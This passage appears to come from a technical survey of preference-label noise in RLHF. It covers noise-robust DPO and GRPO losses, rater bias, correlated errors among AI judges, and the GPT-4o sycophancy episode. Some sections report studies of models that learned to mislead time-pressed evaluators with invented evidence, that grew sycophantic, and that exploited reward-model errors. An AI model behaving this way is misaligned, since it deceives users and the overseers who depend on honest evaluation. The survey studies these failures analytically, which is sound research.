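$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,[1-\sigma(\Delta)] = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

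If raters make no such random mistakes but a bias shifts the gap by b, the probability becomes σ(Δ + b). In the table, response A is better but response B is longer, and the biased raters give B 1.5 extra points for length (b = −1.5). The last three columns show how often the labels favor A.

| True lead of A | No errors | 20% flips | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 38% |
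| 3 | 95% | 77% | 82% |

Flips move every probability toward 50% but never past it, so A still wins most comparisons, though its lead looks smaller. Someone unaware of the flips would infer a lead of 0.57 in the second row and 1.22 in the third. Large leads shrink most because no response can win more than 80% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1.39.

The bias reverses the first two rows. But in the third row, the biased labels are right more often than the flipped ones, so again we can't tell the kind of error from the error rate.

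### What preference noise costs

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the preference labels used in training are wrong. To measure the effect of wrong labels, they used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying in a dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true preferences and was used to measure the win rate, which is how often the trained model's response beat the starting model's.

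Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model won more than half the time at 45% noise, but not at 50%. The factor 1 − 2ε predicts this pattern.

A stronger KL penalty did not help, and neither did more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Removing doubtful pairs helped with some kinds of noise. At one setting, the researchers kept only pairs in which the better response should win at least 80% of the time. This discarded more than half of the data but consistently raised the win rate when the labeling mistakes were mostly in close pairs. It did not help with uniform random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. The filter also relied on the true scores, which a developer would not have.

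How well training tolerates noise depends on the data as well as the flip rate, ε. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyzes a model that must learn opposite preferences for two groups of examples, each of which forms a cluster in the model's internal representation. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the model's error on new examples stays near zero until the flip rate comes close to 50%. With looser clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², and halving the tightness quadruples that number.

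Im and Li tested this by training Llama models on statements that do or do not express a certain attitude. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two clusters of statements were 18.3 units apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 units apart for "desire to remove safety precautions", and accuracy held up at higher flip rates for the first attitude. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated both attitudes more widely and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less and tolerated less noise. A developer could therefore measure this distance before deciding whether ordinary training is safe. The tests measured how well models distinguished preferred from rejected answers, not the quality of the text they wrote.

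### Three ways to change the loss

For a pair in which the label names w as the winner and l as the loser, the policy's margin m and its DPO loss are

$$m = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right], \qquad L(w,l) = -\ln\sigma(m)$$

Here π₀ is the starting policy and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The margin m is the policy's implied estimate of Δ. Swapping the two responses gives L(l, w) = −ln σ(−m).

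One remedy, called forward correction, builds the chance of a flipped label into the model's prediction before comparing that prediction with the label. If labels are flipped with probability ε, the loss becomes −ln[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)], where m is the model's predicted reward gap. This loss is smallest on average when m equals the true gap.

Label smoothing, known in this setting as conservative DPO, hedges each label by mixing in a little of its opposite:

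$$L_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) + \varepsilon\,L(l,w)$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite label instead:

$$L_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This is a backward correction, since it undoes the effect of the noise on the loss. To see why it works, let p = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) be the share of noisy labels that favor response A. Across many labels for the same pair, the average weight on the loss that favors A is

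$$\frac{p(1-\varepsilon) - (1-p)\,\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} = \sigma(\Delta)$$

Clean labels would give the same weight. Under conservative DPO the weight is ε + (1 − 2ε)p, so smoothing shrinks a lead that the flips have already shrunk. The table shows the lead each loss would learn from unlimited labels with 20% flips.

| Loss | True lead of 1 | True lead of 3 |
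|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Forward correction | 1 | 3 |
| Robust DPO | 1 | 3 |

The two DPO variants also respond differently to individual labels. If q is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded choice, ordinary DPO raises the margin with a weight of 1 − q. Chowdhury and colleagues show that conservative DPO subtracts the flip rate ε from this weight, while robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). At 20% flips and q = 0.9, the weights are 0.10 for ordinary, −0.10 for conservative and 0.43 for robust DPO. Conservative DPO therefore lowers the margin once q exceeds 1 − ε, while robust DPO keeps raising it.

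Robust DPO pushes just as hard when the label is wrong, and relies on the more numerous correct labels to outweigh the mistakes. With a limited dataset, a model that can memorize individual labels could widen their margins without end. Scatter grows too. Random flips give the robust loss on one pair a variance of

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,m^2$$

which is 0.44m² at 20% flips, 6m² at 40% and about 25m² at 45%. For a simplified class of policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many samples as DPO with clean labels, the same factor as for flipped rewards.

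They tested the losses by training GPT-2 Large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and the researchers flipped 40% of the 10,000 training preferences. They also applied the same corrections to a reward model and optimized a policy against it with PPO. The table gives the average true reward, which has a maximum of about 1.

| Training labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
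|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Noisy labels, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Noisy labels, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Noisy labels, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The robust loss recovered all of the lost reward in one case and most of it in the other. Smoothing made DPO worse but helped the reward model, so its effect depends on more than the size of the margins. The test was easy because the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards and knew the exact flip rate. On real dialogue data, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51.2% over the starting policy, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

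In practice, developers must guess the flip rate or tune it on held-out data, and overestimating it has a different effect from underestimating it. Suppose the true rate is 20% and A's true lead is 3, so A wins 77% of the labels. If the developer assumes 10%, robust DPO learns a lead of only 1.65. If the developer assumes 30%, the weight (0.77 − 0.3)/0.4 is greater than 1, so the average loss has no minimum and training keeps increasing the learned lead.

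### Correcting rewards directly

The same idea applies to rewards. Wang and colleagues described the errors in 2018 with a confusion matrix C, whose entry in row j and column k is the probability of observing reward level k when the true level is j. If R lists the true reward levels, the corrected rewards are

$$\hat R = C^{-1} R$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the correction changes an observed reward of 0 to −0.14 and an observed reward of 1 to 1.29. The corrected reward then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for a right response and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for a wrong one. Corrected rewards always have a higher variance than the true ones, so Wang and colleagues suggest mixing them with the observed rewards when the added variance is a problem.

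"Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards" estimated the confusion matrix, which gives the probability of observing each reward given the true one, during training. Its algorithm collected repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation and treated the most common one as the true reward. With 10% noise, training on the corrected rewards raised the average score on five Atari games by 85% over training on the noisy ones. But a majority vote can't correct an error that is the same every time the reward is collected.

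*Noise-corrected GRPO* applies the correction to language models. It subtracts the false positive rate ρ⁺ from each reward and divides the result by J before comparing the responses in a group. *Noise-corrected GRPO* points out that this correction alone has no effect in ordinary GRPO. If the observed rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the corrected ones are 1.29, −0.14, −0.14, −0.14, and the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58 in both cases. The algorithm therefore also replaces the group's standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without noise.

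Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, so the correction changes the update. Accuracy rose in every comparison, by 0.5 to 15.5 points with artificial flips. With real reward models as judges, the gains were 2.3 to 6.7 points on grade-school math and 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming.

Some of this improvement may have little to do with noise. Subtracting the group's average already removes ρ⁺, so the correction only divides every advantage by J. That strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, which a developer could also do by lowering the penalty. Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards and 65.7% with clean ones, so removing noise can't be the full explanation. A clean run with an equally weak penalty would show how much the correction adds.

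The results for ordinary GRPO are harder to interpret. As a control, the researchers corrected the rewards but kept the usual standard deviation. By their algebra, this should change nothing, yet accuracy with one reward model fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. The drop was most likely due to chance. The full correction raised accuracy by 2.7 points with that reward model and 2.8 with another, and both gains are smaller than the 3.7-point drop.

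To estimate the error rates, the researchers set aside 20% of the training problems and corrupted half of the correct solutions by changing numbers or adding bugs. A reward model may be better or worse at detecting these mistakes than the policy's own. The method also uses one pair of error rates for all prompts throughout training, although the false positive rate rises when the policy exploits the judge. Zhu and Kang found that correcting for the error rate hardly helps when the errors come from wrong answers in the answer key.

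### When errors depend on the content

All of these corrections assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose raters flip 10% of labels on history questions and 30% on chemistry questions, and a developer corrects for the average of 20%. That rate is too high for history and too low for chemistry, so robust DPO exaggerates clear preferences in history and understates preferences in chemistry. It still ranks the two responses in each pair correctly, but the policy learns more strongly from history than from chemistry.

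In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested errors of this kind on simulated robots. They used RIME, a method that learns a reward model from preferences and checks for wrong labels during training. It keeps labels that agree with the reward model's predictions and reverses those that clearly contradict them. Its designers had tested it on data where every label was equally likely to be flipped.

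The table shows the average return after training when 30% of the labels were wrong. Higher is better.

| Which comparisons the rater gets wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs that differ greatly in joint torque | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs with similar motions | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs the reward model scores almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
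| A mix of the torque and equal-score rules | 338 | 403 | 130 |

Every pattern did more harm than uniform flips for HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but most did less harm for Walker. The results varied widely between the five runs in each setting, with standard deviations of up to 228, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

RIME has difficulty detecting wrong labels on pairs with nearly equal predicted scores because these labels don't contradict a confident prediction by the reward model. At an error rate of 40%, the return on HalfCheetah was 2 with this kind of error, compared with 309 with uniform flips. Errors tied to high torque may be easier to detect because they share an obvious feature. Denoising did not give a reliable advantage. When compared with three methods that have no denoising step, RIME failed to come first in 94% of the HalfCheetah settings and in more than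 half of those for the other robots.

Content-dependent errors can also be less harmful than uniform ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das had a small vision-language model compare images from CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The model chose wrongly 46% of the time, but an agent trained on its choices still learned, reaching a return of −201, compared with −2,237 with uniform flips at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes involved similar images, for which the choice hardly mattered.

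Unlike a rater who likes long answers, none of these artificial raters consistently favored a feature for its own sake. In the torque condition, for example, a large difference in torque made a mistake more likely regardless of which motion was better. The experiments therefore show that methods designed for uniform noise can fail on patterned noise, but don't test the harder case, where raters share a preference for the wrong thing.

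### Why labels alone cannot reveal a shared bias

Let b₁ and b₂ be the undeserved points that all raters give to two responses. The probability that they prefer the first is

$$\sigma\big[(r^*_1 - r^*_2) + (b_1 - b_2)\big] = \sigma\big[(r^*_1 + b_1) - (r^*_2 + b_2)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with scores r\* + b. Raters who overrate length by 1.5 points therefore produce each label with the same probability as raters for whom length is truly worth 1.5 points. Changing the loss function, collecting more labels, or improving the fit cannot distinguish the two cases.

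A correction for random flips can increase the error caused by a systematic bias. In the earlier example, A leads by 1 point, but the length bias makes B appear to lead by 0.5. Robust DPO with an assumed flip rate of 20% treats the 38% of labels that favor A as partly noise and learns a lead of 0.87 for B. Conservative DPO shrinks B's lead to 0.30 but still ranks B higher. A method that reverses labels that contradict its reward model's predictions would tend to reverse the correct ones, because they are in the minority.

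Random flips cause even the clearest winner to lose a share ε of its comparisons. But a 20% loss rate could also mean that 20% of people really prefer the other response. Wang and colleagues note that repeated observations similarly can't distinguish an uncertain true reward from a fixed reward with added noise. They therefore estimate error rates only for tasks with a fixed true reward.

Telling a bias from a real preference takes information from outside the labels. Developers could measure how much length affects raters' choices by asking them to compare two versions of a response that differ only in length. Someone would still have to decide whether length should matter.

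### Do shifted ratings do less harm than random ones?

One experiment seems to show that systematic errors do less harm than random ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on ratings that record both which response is better and by how much. The seven levels run from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better). Their model learns thresholds that divide the gap between the two responses' scores into these levels, so it can treat a slight preference differently from a strong one.

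They then corrupted the ratings in two ways. "Systematic shift noise" moved a rating by one level, and random noise replaced it with any of the seven levels. The table shows the average accuracy of a Llama-3.1-8B reward model on RewardBench, a fixed set of response pairs with known preferences.

| Share of ratings corrupted | Shifted by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
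| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Accuracy did not fall even when every rating was off by one level. Each rating was shifted up or down with equal probability, independently of the others, so the errors averaged zero except at the ends of the scale, where a rating could move only inward. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases, but these errors were random noise in the terms of the earlier sections.

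The shifts were also too small to reverse a preference. A shift could change a rating of +1 only to 0 or +2, whereas random replacement makes it negative three times in seven. The experiment therefore compares small random errors with large ones, so it is unsurprising that the small ones did less harm.

A real test of bias would shift every rating toward the longer response. A one-level shift would turn ties into preferences for the longer response and erase slight preferences for the shorter one, while a two-level shift would reverse those slight preferences. Learned thresholds could absorb a constant shift toward whichever response raters see first, if the model allows different thresholds for positive and negative ratings. They could not absorb a shift toward length, because its direction depends on which response is longer. RewardBench might not reveal the damage, because it doesn't optimize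 a policy against the reward model.

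## Are human raters' errors random or systematic?

Human raters make both random and systematic errors. They often contradict their own earlier choices, and these inconsistencies behave much like random noise. But many raters also share biases, such as a preference for longer or more agreeable responses, and optimization can exploit those. Disagreement rates don't measure how large each kind of error is, because a bias that all raters share causes no disagreement.

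### Slips, tastes and shared leanings

The score that rater i gives to response y has four parts:

$$r_i(y) = r^*(y) + b(y) + t_i(y) + \eta$$

A rater's error on a response y has three parts. The slip η changes each time the rater sees the response. The taste t_i(y) stays the same for rater i but differs between raters, and it averages to zero across all of them. The bias b(y) is shared by most raters. Collecting more labels from the same rater averages out only η, and adding more raters also averages out t_i(y), but b(y) remains in both cases.

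Suppose raters compare responses A and B, and A is truly better. Two raters disagree 30% of the time in each of these cases:

| Cause of the disagreement | A rater contradicts an earlier choice | Labels that favor A |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater prefers A but slips 18% of the time | 30% | 82% |
| 18% of raters have a firm taste for B | 0% | 82% |
| Every rater leans toward B but slips 18% of the time | 30% | 18% |

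Asking the same raters again separates slips from tastes, but it does not expose the shared leaning.

### How often raters disagree

In their study of preference noise, Gao and colleagues cite a finding that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' choices on MT-Bench were noisy. They count any departure from a reference judgment as noise, so the figure combines all three causes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to separate random errors from systematic ones. They examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Raters preferred different responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. They then classified a sample of these disagreements by hand, often assigning more than one cause to each. Length played a part in 38% of the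 MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. They concluded that taste or an unclear request influenced more than 75% of disagreements.

This method probably understates slips. If a rater clicks the wrong button and picks the longer response, the slip can be mistaken for a preference for length. Repeated judgments are better evidence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of AI responses after three days. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points because there were only 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. If all the changes were independent slips, the overall rate implies that each choice had about a 20% chance of departing from the rater's usual preference.

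The usual way of combining labels can turn a difference of taste into a bias. Suppose 60% of people prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones. A reward model fitted to every label scores long answers higher by ln(60/40) = 0.41. If developers keep only the majority vote of five raters, 68% of the labels favor long answers and the gap grows to 0.77. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, optimization multiplies the odds of a long answer by 58 in the first case and by about 2,100 in the second. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predict almost as strong a preference when raters disagree as when they agree.

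### Inconsistent raters are also more permissive

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing inconsistent raters moves the average score in a particular direction. If self-contradiction were pure noise, removing those raters would only make the average more precise. They studied two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people gave scores out of 100, and looked for people who had rated nearly the same content twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

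Some of these contradictions look like noise. For example, one person rated an AI's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Others depend on wording, as when another person gave a harm rating of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled preference and build one from whatever the question makes prominent.

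In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half. Filtering out the less consistent raters raised the average and flipped the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but the detailed results describe a gap between the two halves, so filtering would raise the overall average by only about half that much.

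The scale may explain part of the link, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is also unclear which group is right, because consistent raters can still be inaccurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. If the permissive raters were equally lenient toward every response to a prompt, the offset would cancel in training, but if they were lenient only toward harmful responses, the reward would penalize those responses too little.

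### How a small shared shift enters the reward

Raters may also lean the same way because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that long exposure to distressing material makes raters favor responses that comfort and validate the user. Let f be the share of labels from raters in this state and δ the change in their probability of choosing the comforting response. The overall probability then changes from p₀ to

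$$\bar p = p_0 + f\,\delta$$

If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, an even choice becomes 53% to 47% in its favor. Disagreement between raters hardly changes, falling from 50% to 49.8%. But a reward model that fits the labels gives the comforting response a reward that is ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12 higher. Optimization then multiplies the odds of that response by exp(0.12/β), which is 3.3 at β = 0.1 and 11 at β = 0.05. The shift is the same size whether or not raters' errors are correlated, and correlation only makes it harder to measure.

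The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but gives no evidence for it. The documented strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that it affects preference labels. An audit would check whether preferences drift during a work session, or change for many raters at once when their working conditions change. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after controlling for topic, model version and instructions. If the hypothesis is correct, any effect on trained models should be strongest for prompts about distress or loneliness and nearly absent for neutral questions. Outsiders could test that prediction on public models, but measuring raters' exposure requires data that only developers and their contractors have.

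### Length and agreement with the user

Two leanings have much better support, and one is toward longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF raised rewards largely by making responses longer, and that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the pre-RLHF model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites later work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew toward length in the preference data. People disagree about length but on average prefer more of it, so it is both a matter of taste and a shared leaning.

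Raters also tend to favor responses that agree with the user. Researchers call this agreement sycophancy when it comes at the expense of truth or good judgment. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. People and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic response to a correct one.

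*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this finding. It reexamined three preference datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often human raters' preference for agreement carries over to reward models. For each question on which a user held a false belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others, as the covariance rule predicts.

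A reward model can favor correction on average even if raters favor agreement in most pairs, because the strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their frequency. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine of ten pairs, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these shares into log-odds of choosing agreement, which average 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the correction has the higher average reward.

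Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that labels favor agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person may share the mistaken belief. They did not test this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings are labels of this kind. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

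Adding a new reward signal can reverse which response training favors. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering response 0.2 lower than a frank one, while user ratings score it 0.6 higher. If the two are combined in a weighted average, training favors the frank response when user ratings have less than a quarter of the weight and the flattering response when they have more.

Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released it anyway. OpenAI began a full rollback on April 28. The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward, because both relied on users' approval. More ratings would not have helped. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in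 GPT-4o*, so random error in the average rating must have been tiny.

OpenAI's account is an early assessment rather than a controlled experiment. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and did not report how much each change contributed.

### Does RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. The model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers in one task, and wrote programs in the other. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The false positive rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

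| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval, in points | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human raters' approval rose, although the models' answers were hardly more accurate. After training on the stories, the models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers.

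Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the effect to bugs. The training code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the stories at all. As a result, the reward could only favor arguments that sounded right, and the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly.

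Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They then withheld the full stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, as it had originally. This undercuts their claim that the missing text fully explains the original pattern.

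The original researchers replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that shortened inputs are common in practice. They hid the stories from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long text. Critics answered that the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention these restrictions.

The critique examined one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, the code truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions, and nobody has rerun that experiment with the full text. The human results still show that people with little time can become worse at spotting a model's wrong answers after it trains on an uninformative reward, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the policy can learn the right answers and the reward model can recognize them.

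### When correct labels spread a bias

Preference data can also pick up a bias that the raters don't have. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes how this can happen because raters compare responses written by the model in training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half of its responses were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each prompt, and the researchers paired the best with the worst.

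In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. With human raters, the figures were similar, at 36.05% and 1.31%. These labels were mostly correct, because the responses with the keyword were better. When GPT-4.1 compared responses that differed mainly in the keyword, it preferred the one without it 79.4% of the time. But the reward model fitted to the rankings scored the response with the keyword higher in 76.9% of such matched pairs. After training with PPO or DPO, the share of responses that mentioned "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100%.

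The keyword became more common for two reasons. First, it accompanied the policy's better responses, and such a feature spreads even under a perfect reward. Best-of-n selection with four independent reward models that had no preference for the keyword also made it more common. Second, the reward model had learned an error. To isolate that error's effect, Hahm and colleagues used the skewed preferences to train two other models, in which the keyword did not accompany quality. The keyword's frequency rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, far less than in the original model.

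The same method amplified brand promotion, sexism and statements about self-preservation. Collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model slowed the keyword's spread only in the fourth and fifth rounds, when quality also improved more slowly. The researchers had built the link between quality and bias into the model, and it is not known whether such links arise in ordinary training. The effect can occur without the model intending to influence its training.

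### The balance depends on the task

Human raters make both random and systematic errors, in proportions that depend on what they judge and how they check it. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), two people who checked whether a response broke a specific rule agreed 88.9% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who compared the persuasiveness of arguments agreed only 56.0% of the time. If independent random errors caused all the disagreement, raters would be wrong about 6% of the time on the first task and 33% on the second. However, differences in taste probably explain much of the disagreement about persuasiveness.

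High agreement can also come from shared mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' study, programming evaluators' judgments had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the programs' correctness. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between two evaluators would have been about 0.49² = 0.24. It was probably higher partly because they checked programs in the same way, with an average of 2.4 simple tests and no complex inputs. A program that fails only on complex inputs would pass most of these checks, and hiring more evaluators who test this way would not change that.

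## How correlated are the errors of AI judges, reward models and human raters?

AI judges often make the same mistakes on the same items. In studies of judge panels, the average correlation between two judges' errors ranges from about 0.2 to 0.6, so nine or even 32 judges can provide as little information as two independent ones. Accurate models tend to share more of their errors than weak models do. People's errors look more independent, but the comparisons are biased in people's favor. Few researchers have measured which errors people and AI judges share.

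### What correlation does to an average

Suppose k judges score the same items. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ across items. The error of their average then has the variance

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Each judge's error can be modeled as the sum of a part that all judges share and an independent part. If the error has variance σ² and the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of that variance, averaging over more judges shrinks the independent part's contribution toward zero, but the variance of the average error never falls below ρσ². A policy trained on the average score can exploit the shared error that remains.

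The average of n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the panel's variance gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with ρ = 0.391 are equivalent to 9/4.128 = 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only 1/0.391 = 2.56.

| Error correlation ρ | 3 judges | 9 judges | 32 judges | Unlimited judges |
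|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula misses any error that is the same on every item. For example, if all responses in a test set are long and every judge gives the same bonus for length, that bonus does not change the correlation. The formula also describes the spread of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that correlations between pairs of judges do not determine how often all of them are wrong at once.

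### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models as judges on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. For these three datasets, 100 people had labeled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. The fourth dataset was RewardBench.

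To estimate what independent judges would achieve, Kohli measured how often each judge made each kind of mistake and simulated votes drawn independently at those rates. For the three human-labeled datasets, the simulation used separate rates for easy, medium and hard items.

| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
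| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On the human-labeled datasets, the majority vote of the nine judges was 8 to 22 points less accurate than it would have been if their errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, while fewer than one such item would be expected with independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected with independent errors.

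More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. Weights that took the correlations into account closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation on MNLI to 0.46.

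A panel with few effective votes can still beat its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts checked labels for online shopping data. They were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's best judges also had the advantage of being chosen in hindsight, since a developer needs correct answers to know which judge is best.

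### Are people's errors more independent?

Kohli estimates that human panels have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. By the formula, this implies error correlations of only 0.08 to 0.16. Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the recorded distribution, treating raters as interchangeable rather than tracking individuals.

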